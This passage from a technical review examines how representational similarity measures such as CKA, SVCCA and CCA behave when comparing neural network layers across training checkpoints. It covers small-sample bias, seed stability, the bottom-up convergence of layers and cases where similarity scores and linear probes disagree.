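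Other maps look similar but compare layers. Raghu and colleagues compared every layer during training with every layer of the finished network and concluded that layers near the input settle first. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) compared the layers of a 254-million-parameter language model with each other at three checkpoints. Nearly all the layers were alike at first, but the map later split into blocks of neighbouring layers. Those blocks show which layers resemble each other at a single checkpoint, so their edges don't mark times of fast change.

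### How the reference checkpoint shapes the curve

Many papers plot a single row of the map, which requires choosing a reference checkpoint. The usual "convergence" curve uses the last one. In the example, the curve runs 0.29, 0.38, 0.99, 1.00. It always ends at 1 because the final point compares the last checkpoint with itself, even if the layer is still changing. If training had ended at checkpoint 2, the curve would have been 1.00, 1.00, and the layer would have seemed settled from the start.

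The layer's similarity to the first checkpoint is 1.00, 1.00, 0.41 and 0.29 across the four checkpoints. Checkpoints 3 and 4 have a direct similarity of 0.99, so the layer changed only slightly between them, but that change moved it further from the first checkpoint. The drop from 0.41 to 0.29 therefore suggests a larger change than the one that occurred.

Comparing each checkpoint with the starting model is useful for measuring drift. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compares each checkpoint of a fine-tuning run with the pretrained model and treats a fall in CKA as movement away from pretraining. This comparison is less useful for a long pretraining run, because a layer may soon have little in common with its random starting point. This may be why *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), which compares OLMo checkpoints with the untrained model, reports a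 less clear signal during general pretraining than during the more focused second stage.

Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one shows how fast the representation is changing (the scores are 1.00, 0.49 and 0.99 in the example). This locates the fast change, but many small changes, each scoring 0.99, can add up to a large one. The full map contains all three curves. With 50 checkpoints, it needs only 1,225 comparisons per layer and no training, so there is little reason to compute just one row.

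### Choosing the inputs

A similarity score describes how a layer responds to a particular set of passages. If few of them contain a repeated name, a new induction circuit may hardly affect the score. The score also depends on how the researcher reduces each passage to a single row of activations. Cheng and colleagues used the last token's activations from each of 15,000 texts. *PRISM* (2026) averages over all the tokens in a text, which could dilute a change that affects only a few of them.

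*PRISM* compares language models before and after mid-training (a stage of further training on selected data) and again after reinforcement learning. How much the representations shifted during mid-training, and in which layers, depended on both the model and the input text. By contrast, *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports highly similar CKA maps for the same model on different datasets. These results are compatible because the second study compared layers within one model. The broad relations between layers may hold across many kinds of text even if the amount of change between two checkpoints depends on the text. When comparing checkpoints, it seems wise to compute the map on at least two kinds of text.

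*PRISM* also found that reinforcement learning left CKA almost unchanged while benchmark scores rose, and attributed all the representational change to mid-training. That conclusion is too strong, because CKA is so insensitive to low-variance directions that reinforcement learning could have added useful ones without visibly lowering CKA.

### Bias from small samples

CKA is too high when it is computed on too few inputs. Each input is perfectly similar to itself, so the diagonals of K and L are always positive and agree. In the four-token example, the diagonal contributes 8 of the numerator's 16.

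Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for matrices of unrelated random numbers. When both have p neurons and n inputs, it reduces to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

Two unrelated matrices have a CKA of about 0.5 when there are as many neurons as inputs, and about 0.80 with 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs. Cheng and colleagues had 1,024 neurons and 15,000 inputs, for which the formula gives 0.06. The inflation is usually smaller for real activations, which vary mainly along far fewer directions than there are neurons.

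This bias can also produce a false trend during training. Cheng and colleagues found that the variance in their models' activations first spread over more directions and later concentrated in fewer. The bias would rise and fall with that spread, even on a fixed set of inputs. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) shows a related problem in language models, where adding random noise to a representation can raise ordinary CKA.

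The standard correction sets the diagonals of K and L to zero and estimates HSIC as

HSIC = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + S(K)S(L) / ((n−1)(n−2)) − (2/(n−2)) Σᵢ rᵢ(K)rᵢ(L)] / (n(n−3))

where S is the sum of all the entries in a matrix and rᵢ is the sum of row i. The two extra terms do the work of centering. Debiased CKA divides this estimate for K and L by the square root of the product of the estimates for K with itself and L with itself. When Murphy and colleagues compared random matrices with 1,024 inputs and up to 250,000 neurons, debiased CKA stayed near 0 while the ordinary score climbed. The debiased score can be negative, so its range is −1 to 1.

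Recording only some of the neurons, which is normal in neuroscience, causes a different error. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard correction then gives scores that are too low. If two populations of neurons represent the inputs identically, but the number of neurons sampled from each only equals the representation's effective number of dimensions, the score is about 0.5 instead of 1. Researchers can easily avoid this in an artificial network by saving the whole layer.

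Even debiased CKA is not strictly unbiased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance. They study a distance that can be estimated without bias:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

K and L are first divided by the number of neurons, and each term needs its own correction for sampling. CKD doesn't cancel overall scale, so it would detect a doubling of all the activations in a layer. That could help in checkpoint studies, but growth in scale could also hide subtler changes. Xiong and colleagues don't present CKD as better than CKA, and they recommend using several measures together.

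### Stability across seeds

An edge in one run's map might not recur with a different seed. Cheng and colleagues trained each of their four types of model with three seeds for 10 billion tokens and compared the resulting layer-by-layer maps. Corresponding entries differed by only 0.014 to 0.020 on average, and the correlation between maps was above 0.99. This is good evidence that the relations between layers are stable across seeds at that point in training. The comparison doesn't test whether changes happen at the same time in each run, and two runs can have the same map even if their representations have little in common.

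Direct comparisons between runs show less agreement. *TextTeacher* (2026) reports CKA for three small image transformers that differed only in their seeds. The early layers were similar, but the deeper ones varied substantially. Adding a language-based training objective made the deeper layers more alike. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) compares small language models across 30 seeds and finds that training first on part of an artificial grammar also made runs more similar. The similarity between runs therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture and layer.

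In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied an image network partway through training, slightly altered the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. They compared the networks' representations using angular CKA, which converts the CKA score into an angle from 0 (identical) to π/2. Earlier and larger alterations led to less similar final representations. The angle was above zero even when the loss did not rise along the straight line between the two sets of final weights.

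A "convergence" curve measures a run's approach to its own last checkpoint, which would have been different with another seed. To check whether an edge in the map is typical of the training procedure, a researcher can compute a map for each seed and see whether the edge appears at about the same step.

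## Whether layers settle from the bottom up

The best-known finding from comparing checkpoints is that layers near the input reach their final form before layers near the output. Raghu and colleagues reported it in the paper that introduced SVCCA and called it convergence "from the bottom up", with the input at the bottom. Most later tests of the same kind have found a similar order, but researchers agree less about its cause.

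### The 2017 experiment on image networks

Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. The residual network had three groups of ten blocks, with skip connections that add a block's input to its output, so each block only has to learn a change to its input.

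At several points in training, they used SVCCA to compare every layer with every layer of the finished network. Each point gave a square map whose diagonal shows how similar each layer was to its own final form. In both networks, layers near the input came to match their final form first.

The very top layers were an exception, probably because the labels largely determine what the last layer must output. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained groups of CIFAR-10 networks from different random weights. The networks' outputs on the training images ended up nearly identical, although the layers just below still differed.

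### Freeze Training

If the lower layers finish early, updating them for the rest of the run wastes computation. Raghu and colleagues therefore proposed Freeze Training, which freezes layers one at a time, starting at the input. In a network with L layers, layer l trains for a fraction l/L of the run. With ten layers, the first would train for 10% and the fifth for 50%. In the residual network, they froze whole blocks on the same schedule.

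The schedule saves computation in the backward pass, which works from the output towards the input to calculate how each weight should change. This pass can stop at the lowest layer that is still training, but the forward pass must still run through every layer. If all ten layers need the same amount of computation and the backward pass needs twice as much as the forward pass (a common rule of thumb), the schedule saves about 30% of the total.

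Raghu and colleagues found that Freeze Training also seemed to improve accuracy on new images. They compared the method to early stopping, which ends training before the network overfits, but with a different stopping point for each layer. They plotted the results as curves averaged over ten runs and did not state the size of either benefit in the text.

This success is only modest evidence that the lower layers had settled. The schedule froze layers according to their position, not their SVCCA scores, and the layers above could have adapted to a frozen layer that was good enough but had not settled. Raghu and colleagues didn't report results for freezing layers in the opposite order.

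Results from later freezing methods vary with the network and the timing. *FreezeOut* (Brock, Lim and colleagues, 2017) cut training time for residual networks by 20% without reducing accuracy. In DenseNets, which have more skip connections, it cut training time by up to 20% but lowered accuracy by 3%, and it brought no improvement in an older design called VGG. *Egeria* (2022) reports that freezing parts of a residual network at epoch 20 or 50 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) could lower accuracy by nearly 2%. Freezing layers according to their gradients, which measure how strongly the loss responds to each weight, still lowered accuracy by about 1% for a 20% speedup.

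The best order for freezing layers may also change when the data change. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) recommends freezing the layers near the output during continued pretraining, in which a finished language model is trained further on new text. Layers that settled first in the original run could still be the most useful ones to update later.

### Tests on other networks

Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, also found that layers near the input tend to converge faster, and named the pattern "Layer Convergence Bias". *Layer Freezing & Data Sieving* (2022) reports the same order in sparse training, which keeps many of a network's weights at zero.

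Morcos and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and update an internal memory, on two collections of English text. During training, they used projection-weighted CCA to compare each layer with its final form. Lower layers settled first on both collections, and a deeper network trained on the larger one showed a similar pattern. Replacing the method's weighted average with a plain one noticeably changed the result for the deeper network.

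The weighting matters because the directions within a layer settle at different times. Morcos and colleagues found that many were still changing after the network's performance had levelled off. They compared the 100 most settled directions midway through training with the 100 least settled. The first group stayed stable, while the second soon lost its correlation with the layer at other points in training. They regard the unstable directions as noise, so in their results a "converged" layer is one whose dominant directions have stopped changing.

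Some networks do not settle from the bottom up. In Saphra and Lopez's two-layer language model, the lower layer settled slightly later than the upper one, and Sharon and Dar found that the layers of vision transformers changed together.

### Pythia models of different sizes

*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) reports the most direct test on transformer language models. It studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints across the 143,000 steps of training. Each transformer layer has an attention part and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The paper used CKA to compare each part's output, not the residual stream, with its output at the last checkpoint.

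Earlier layers settled first at every model size. By 20% of training, the average CKA in the largest model was 0.8 for the MLPs and 0.7 for attention, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models. In larger models, more of the later layers also settled early.

Size may not fully explain the faster convergence. The peak learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, was 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.00016 for the largest. Smaller steps alone could have kept the large model closer to its final state. Diehl Martinez and colleagues point instead to the weight matrices. In most of the models, attention layers whose matrices used more of their available dimensions tended to settle earlier, but the researchers note that this is only a correlation.

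Their definition of early convergence was also lenient, requiring a CKA of only 0.45 within the first 10% of training. In the earlier four-checkpoint example, two checkpoints had a CKA of 0.49 even though one of the layer's two neurons had become five times as strong between them.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) used a stricter measure on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The method builds a dictionary for each layer from the layer's activations at particular tokens, adding an activation whenever the existing entries can't reconstruct it well. The similarity between two checkpoints is the number of tokens in both dictionaries divided by the number in either. Only the first two layers reached a perfect match with the final model, and only in the last third of training.

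This agrees with the CKA results on which layers settle first, but it puts the settling much later. CKA depends mostly on high-variance directions, so a layer can score 0.8 while its low-variance directions are still changing. A few borderline tokens could lower the dictionary score below 1, so it may make a layer look less settled than it is.

*Layer by Layer* (2025) also found that Pythia's earliest layers changed little after the initial phase of training. The middle layers changed the most, more than the layers nearest the output. This fits the claim that early layers settle quickly, but it doesn't suggest that the rest settle in order from the bottom up.

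### Evidence for a top-down order

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, reports an order that seems to contradict the SVCCA result. Billa trained transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks, including copying, sorting and modular arithmetic, and measured each layer with RankMe. RankMe estimates how many dimensions a layer's activations effectively use:

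RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the activation matrix divided by the sum of all the singular values. It equals 1 when all the variation lies along a single direction, and k when it is spread evenly over k directions.

RankMe fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps and later recovered. The fall was greatest near the output in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa compared layer by layer. On modular arithmetic, for example, the first layer of an eight-layer model used about 14.8 dimensions at the low point, while the last used 2.3. Billa suggests that layers near the output adapt first because they receive the strongest gradients.

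The two findings are compatible, because Billa's layer comparison measured how far each layer had collapsed at the low point, while Raghu and colleagues measured when each layer came to resemble its final form. A layer near the output could change the most at the start and still be among the last to reach its final form. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), which applied RankMe and a related measure to OLMo and Pythia checkpoints, found the same three phases across the network's depth. All the layers may go through similar changes in dimension, even if they approach their final representations at different times.

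### Other reasons a layer can look settled

A layer can resemble its final form because training barely changed it. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* describes trained networks in which resetting some layers to their initial random weights does not harm performance. Many of those layers had hardly changed during training.

SVCCA can also give a layer near the input a high score before training starts. Suppose the first layer only takes weighted sums of the input and has at least as many neurons as the input has numbers. Random and trained weights will then almost always preserve all the information in the input, and a linear transformation can convert one set of outputs into the other. CCA ignores differences of this kind, so it gives the layer a score of 1 at step 0. Real layers also apply a nonlinearity, which lowers the score, but the signal has passed through fewer nonlinearities in layers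 near the input than in those further up. Architecture can raise CKA too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models with each other and found an average CKA of 0.864 before training and 0.612 after it.

It therefore helps to measure how much of the distance from its starting score each layer has covered. If s₀ is a layer's similarity to its final form at step 0 and sₜ is its similarity at step t, that share is

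(sₜ − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

Suppose a lower layer's score starts at 0.80 and reaches 0.95, while an upper layer's starts at 0.20 and reaches 0.80. Both have covered 75% of the distance from their starting score to 1, although the lower layer looks much more settled. This calculation assumes that equal differences in score mean equal amounts of change, which is only roughly true, but it would reveal a layer that started near its final score.

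Connections between layers are another possible cause. Changing one layer changes the inputs to every layer above it but to none below. The upper layers' activations could therefore seem to settle later even if all the layers' weights settled at the same time. Skip connections complicate the comparison by copying lower layers' activations upwards. In Raghu and colleagues' residual network, this produced stripes of high similarity between different layers. If a block adds only a small change to what it receives, its output can look settled while that change is still developing. Diehl Martinez and colleagues largely avoided this copying by measuring each part's output separately, but those outputs still depended on the layers below.

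Comparing weights avoids the problem, since each layer has its own. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) compared the weights of a three-layer transformer as it learned to predict pseudorandom number sequences. The embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers, reached a usable state first, and the deeper layers then changed faster. This is some evidence that the order isn't caused only by how activations pass through the network, although it comes from a small model on an unusual task.

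A falling learning rate can make every layer look settled, because the weights move less at each step. In *Egeria*, the layers' convergence scores shifted when the schedule lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, then soon levelled off again, so the earlier plateaus had lasted only while the rate stayed the same. A falling learning rate is unlikely to explain the early convergence of the largest Pythia model, because Pythia's rate followed a cosine curve and was still about 90% of its peak at 20% of training. A lower rate also wouldn't by itself explain why some layers settle before others, since it slows them all.

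Even if lower layers stop changing first, they may not have reached the best solution. Chen and colleagues argue that the loss is flatter around the solutions that lower layers reach, which makes their gradients more stable and lets them train faster. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) mentions another possibility, that the gradients reaching these layers vanish as the loss falls. In that case, a layer might stop changing while it still had something useful to learn, and a similarity curve would look much the same as it would under Chen and colleagues' explanation.

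### What the settled layers represent

The bottom-up result concerns when layers settle but doesn't identify what they represent. If the first layer of the Lanyon model had a CKA of 0.95 with its final form, the layer might already record which token came before each one, or it might represent little more than each token's identity.

Chen and colleagues found that lower layers tend to learn the parts of the target function that vary slowly with the input, while deeper layers learn the parts that vary quickly. This gives some support to the idea that networks learn simple properties first and store them in the lower layers. But the finding is about the function a network learns, and it doesn't show that a particular property, such as part of speech, is in a particular layer.

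Morcos and colleagues' results also suggest that early layers may settle on representations that have little to do with the task. They trained some CIFAR-10 networks on the correct labels and others on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The early layers were equally similar across networks, whichever labels the networks had learned from. Morcos and colleagues suggest that these layers contained general detectors for features such as edges.

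## Where similarity scores and probes agree and disagree

A researcher can plot both similarity and probe scores from a layer's activations saved at every checkpoint, but the two curves sometimes disagree. The similarity score can stay nearly constant while a property disappears from the layer, or the layer can change a great deal while every probe's score stays the same. This is partly because CKA and CCA are averages over a very large number of probes.

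### Similarity as average agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derived this link by asking how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree. Let X hold a layer's centered activations for n inputs, and let the target z be a list of n numbers, one for each input. For a probe, these would be the labels. A readout w turns the activations into predictions Xw, and the best readout maximises

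(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term is large when the predictions line up with the target. The second is a penalty, and the matrix G determines which readouts are expensive. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = (1/n) G⁻¹Xᵀz, so the best predictions are

Xw = Pz, where P = (1/n) XG⁻¹Xᵀ

The same steps for the other checkpoint, Y, give predictions Qz. The dot product of the two sets of predictions, zᵀPQz, measures how much the readouts agree on this target.

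Now let the target be random, with a mean square of 1 for each input and no correlation between inputs. The average of zᵢzⱼ is then 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal of PQ survives the averaging:

average of zᵀPQz = Σᵢ (PQ)ᵢᵢ = Σᵢⱼ PᵢⱼQᵢⱼ

This has the same form as the numerator of CKA. If G is the identity matrix, P and Q are the similarity matrices K and L, each divided by n. In that case, linear CKA is exactly the average agreement between the checkpoints divided by the square root of the product of each checkpoint's average agreement with itself.

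If G is instead the activation covariance, XᵀX/n, and the two layers have the same number of directions, the same calculation gives the average of the squared CCA correlations, ρᵢ². SVCCA averages ρᵢ without squaring, so its link to readouts is only approximate.

CKA therefore penalises large readout weights, whereas CCA penalises only large predictions. A direction with a tenth of the usual activation size needs weights ten times as large to produce the same output, so CKA's readouts make little use of it, while CCA's can use it as easily as a strong direction. In the terms used earlier for probes, CCA corresponds to least squares with no penalty on the weights, and CKA to ridge regression with an extremely large λ. GULP, another measure that Harvey and colleagues analyse, uses ridge readouts with a moderate λ and so falls between the two.

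Each random target assigns every passage an arbitrary number unrelated to language. With 1,000 passages, a centered target can vary in 999 independent ways, and a property such as "this token is a repeat" is only one of them. The average agreement across targets can therefore stay high even when agreement on that property drops to zero.

Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the targets on which two representations agree most and least. The lowest agreement is usually uninformative when there are more inputs than neurons, because some targets are then unrelated to anything in the layer, and even a layer compared with itself scores zero on them. Their framework also lets a researcher weight the targets. Putting all the weight on one property would compare the checkpoints on that property alone, but this requires labels, which similarity scores normally don't need.

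A high average doesn't guarantee that two representations agree on every property. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), two representations that are equivalent for reconstructing the whole input are also equivalent for any task whose answer the input determines. Equivalence for reconstruction is a much stronger condition than a CKA near 1.

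### A property that disappears while CKA stays at 0.9999

Suppose a layer of the Lanyon model has two neurons. The first neuron's column of activations, a, records whether each token belongs to a name and has a squared length of 100. The second neuron's column, b, records whether each token is a repeat and has a squared length of 1. Both columns are centered and uncorrelated with each other. At the next checkpoint, a is unchanged, but the second neuron's column is now c, which records whether each token is inside quotation marks. Column c is as long as b and uncorrelated with both a and b.

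A linear probe for repetition has an R² of 1 at the first checkpoint, because b is one of the columns. By the second checkpoint, the layer has lost the property completely. Neither a nor c helps to predict b, so the probe's R² is 0.

For CKA, only a contributes to the numerator, which is 100² = 10,000. The squared entries of each similarity matrix sum to 100² + 1² = 10,001. CKA is therefore 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999.

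CCA matches a with itself (correlation 1) and b with c (correlation 0), so the mean is 0.5. SVCCA first keeps only enough directions to hold 99% of the variance. Because a alone holds 100/101, or 99.01%, SVCCA discards b and c before the comparison and returns 1. If the researcher applied the 99% rule to the singular values instead, which are 10 and 1, a would hold only 91% of the total, so SVCCA would keep both columns and return 0.5.

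| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe R² for repetition | Falls from 1 to 0 |
| Mean CCA | 0.5 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.91 |
| Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 0.02 |
| CKA | 0.9999 |
| SVCCA at 99% of variance | 1 |

Mean CCA looks sensitive here only because the layer has two directions. In a layer with 500, losing one would lower the mean from 1 to 0.998, which would be hard to see on a plot. The penalty explains why CKA hides weak directions in particular, but averaging can hide any single direction in a wide layer.

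Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived a general version of the CKA result. If noise of equal variance replaces the activations along direction k, then

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. For a score closely related to Procrustes distance, the loss is λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ, without the squares. In the example, that score would fall to 0.99. The formulas fitted well when Cloos and colleagues disturbed single directions in five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains.

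Cloos and colleagues also tested whether a high similarity score guarantees that a property is readable. They started with an artificial dataset of random numbers, adjusted it until its similarity to a neural recording was close to the maximum, and checked along the way what a linear classifier could decode. In one experiment, the recorded monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of some dots. When the researchers optimised for CKA, the artificial data came close to a perfect score, but the classifier was still worse at telling which of the two the monkey was attending to than it was with the real recordings.

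This is a stress test, since nothing in the procedure favored keeping information that CKA overlooks, whereas a network in training has to keep whatever lowers its loss. The result shows that a property can be unreadable despite a high CKA, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Deleting directions from BERT

In the test described earlier, Ding and colleagues also tracked how accurately a linear probe could tell positive from negative sentences as they deleted BERT's weakest directions. The table gives the probe's accuracy at the point where, by each measure, the deletions changed the representation more than a different random seed did.

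| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact layer) | 0% | 80% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Removing 97% of the layer's 768 directions left only about 23. Guessing would score 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance by the time CKA detected the damage. This is much better evidence than the two-column example, because it shows that a real network can keep useful information in the directions to which CKA is least sensitive. However, it covers only one property, and the damage is artificial, since training doesn't usually remove a layer's weakest directions in order.

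Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) detected the loss earliest, but it had the opposite fault of reacting more to a change of seed than to a change of layer. Ding and colleagues suggest that CCA gives too much weight to a network's unimportant directions, which contain noise that differs between seeds but tends to be similar across layers of the same network. Checkpoints from one run also share a seed, so this fault matters less for a single run's curve than for comparisons between runs.

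To make the comparison more systematic, Ding and colleagues assembled collections of representations and, in each collection, used the representation with the best score on some test as the reference. They checked whether representations further from the reference also had a larger difference in test score. The table gives the rank correlations for four of these comparisons, where 1 would mean that ordering the representations by distance and by score difference gave the same result.

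| What varied | Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted directions and seed | Sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences built to defeat a shortcut | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences involving numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

All three measures agreed well with the probe when the representations came from different layers, and CKA agreed best. Depth alone could produce much of that correlation, though, since distant layers differ in almost everything. CKA did worse than the other two when the representations differed in weak directions.

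The models in the third row differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the harder ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA tracked those differences best, so some of the sensitivity to seeds it was criticised for reflected real differences in behaviour. None of the measures worked well in the last row.

Ding and colleagues compared layers, networks trained from different seeds, and damaged copies, but not checkpoints. *ReSi* (2024) later extended this kind of testing to 24 similarity measures and six tests, on image, text and graph models. Anyone with a set of checkpoints could run the same test by correlating each measure's distance from the last checkpoint with the change in a probe's score.

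### When similarity falls and the probe stays the same

The two-column example can also be reversed, so that b stays and an unrelated column of equal size replaces a. The probe for repetition still has an R² of 1, but CKA between the checkpoints is 0.0001. Mean CCA is 0.5, the same as when b disappeared, so it does not show which column changed.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied a case closer to what happens in a classifier. They took a set of activations that a flat boundary separates into two classes and moved one class further and further away, in a direction that left the boundary and its margin intact. The same linear classifier works equally well before and after the move. But as the distance grows, CKA with the original activations approaches

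(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖² / s) × √D

where ρ is the share of points that stayed put (at most half), m is their average, s is the average squared length of all the original points, and D is the effective number of dimensions. With two equal classes, ‖m‖²/s = 0.05 and D = 16, CKA would approach 0.2.

This drop may matter, because a distinction that used to be one of many now dominates the layer, which may affect later layers. But if the next layer's weights map the direction of the move to zero, nothing downstream changes.

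The formula also applies when a single input's activations move far from the rest. Then ρ/(1 − ρ) is roughly 1/n, so with thousands of inputs, one outlier can bring CKA close to zero even if every other row of the matrix stays the same. It is sensible to recompute CKA without the few inputs with the largest activations before treating a sudden fall as a developmental event.

A representation can change continuously while the network's outputs stay fixed. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged for any invertible matrix Q, but it can stretch and skew the hidden representations. They arranged the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task. Applying Q can change CKA, but it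 doesn't affect an unpenalised linear probe, which can undo the transformation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks computing the same function can have a CKA arbitrarily close to 0.

These proofs show which solutions exist, but training may never reach the strange ones. Braun and colleagues found that networks robust to noise in their weights have little freedom in their representations, which must reflect the task. Robustness to noise in the inputs imposes no such limit. Training on small batches of data makes the weights noisy, so it may discourage the more arbitrary representations, though this is a guess about ordinary training that they did not prove.

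### Flat probe curves in an LSTM language model

In Saphra and Lopez's 2018 experiment, the SVCCA scores changed but the probe scores did not. Their language model was a two-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They trained it for 50 epochs on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia and measured it after each epoch.

Saphra and Lopez trained small nonlinear classifiers on each layer's activations to predict tags for the part of speech, meaning and topic (the article the word came from) of both the current word and the next one. The probes' performance barely changed throughout training, even though the model's predictions were improving and SVCCA showed the layers moving towards their final form. They concluded that probes are "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics" and used only SVCCA for the rest of the paper.

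Saphra and Lopez instead trained a separate LSTM tagger for each kind of tag and used SVCCA to compare its layers with the language model's at each epoch. These scores did change during training. The recurrent layers were most similar to the part-of-speech tagger, while similarity to the topic tagger was lowest and took longest to stabilise. In the lower recurrent layer, similarity to every tagger fell at first and then recovered. They suggest that the model began with simple features useful for all the tasks and then replaced them with more specialised ones.

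Their conclusion about probes is too strong, because the LSTM's probe scores could easily have risen and levelled off before the first measurement. The batches held 40 sequences of 35 tokens, so that measurement came after about 160,000 updates to the weights. In ALBERT, probe scores for parts of speech had levelled off by step 100,000, although updates in such different models aren't directly comparable.

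The probes may also have had little room to improve. Saphra and Lopez point out that memorising each word's usual tag could have given them a high score from the start. Predicting the next word's tag avoids that problem, but uncertainty about the next word limits accuracy. Even the tagger Saphra and Lopez trained for this task was right only 50% of the time.

The flat curves are also consistent with the changing SVCCA scores. The tags could have remained equally readable while the layers changed in other ways, as in the example where a changes and b stays. Saphra and Lopez reasoned that the probes must have missed something because the language model was improving, but it might have been improving at things that none of their tags describe, such as predicting which particular noun is likely to come next.

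Later studies found that probe scores do change during training. Probe scores on RoBERTa, as described earlier, rose steeply near the start of training. When Nikoulina and colleagues probed their own RoBERTa checkpoints, scores for syntax peaked early, while scores for names and semantic roles kept improving. Chiang and colleagues saw a probe score fall in ALBERT. So the earlier conclusion may hold for those probes on that model when measured a whole epoch apart, but not for probing in general.

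Like probing, the tagger method needs labels, and each tagger was trained on between about 665,000 and 943,000 tagged tokens. Some of the labels took little effort to obtain, because software assigned the coarse part-of-speech tags and the topic labels were article titles, but they would have been just as easy to obtain for a probe.

Similarity to a tagger is also harder to interpret than a probe score. Two language models that differed only in their seed reached a maximum similarity of about 0.64, so Saphra and Lopez treated that as the practical ceiling instead of 1. Taggers trained on shuffled tags still resembled the language model to some extent, and for topic, the shuffled tagger scored higher than the real one. A tagger's layers evidently contain much besides the tag, and the similarity score reflects all of it.

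Saphra and Lopez report that their SVCCA experiments took hours, while probing took days. SVCCA can use the same tagger for every epoch, but probing requires a new classifier for each layer at each epoch. Part of the probing time was spent rerunning the language model whenever a probe trained. A checkpoint study can avoid this by saving the activations once.

### Comparing probe decisions over 4,000 epochs

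Probes can also be used to measure similarity. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, compared CKA with a score based on the predictions of probes from different epochs. They trained image classifiers for 4,000 epochs, continuing long after the networks labelled every training image correctly. They kept the learning rate constant, so a falling rate could not make the layers look stable.

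For each layer and each sampled epoch, Sharon and Dar trained a linear probe to predict an image's class. To compare two epochs, they chose three training images at random and took 2,500 points on the plane through them as artificial inputs. They repeated this for 500 planes. Their measure, decision regions similarity, is the share of these 1.25 million points on which the two epochs' probes choose the same class.

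Unlike accuracy, this score can distinguish between equally accurate probes that make different mistakes. It depends only on information relevant to the classes, while CKA depends mainly on whatever varies most. However, the points on the planes are blends of photographs, and it isn't clear how much a network's behaviour on them matters. The probes' training is also partly random, so two probes for the same epoch could disagree. Their agreement would be a useful baseline.

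On both measures, the most surprising result came from the first layer of ResNet-18, a residual network trained with Adam. Adam is a form of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Early in training, the first layer moved away from its random starting state. Once the network fitted all its training data, the layer moved back and resembled that random state more than it resembled the checkpoints that had performed best on new images. It also came to resemble other random initialisations, so it wasn't just returning to its own starting weights.

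CKA and the probe-based score disagreed about how far the first layer returned toward its random state and for how long. The layer's CKA stayed high throughout, which suggests that it hardly changed. Its decision regions varied more, so the information relevant to the classes had changed considerably. They also showed that the return was temporary, because the layer differed from its random state again by the end of training. The probes therefore cast doubt on a conclusion that a researcher could reasonably draw from the CKA map alone, that the first layer barely learned anything and then unlearned it.

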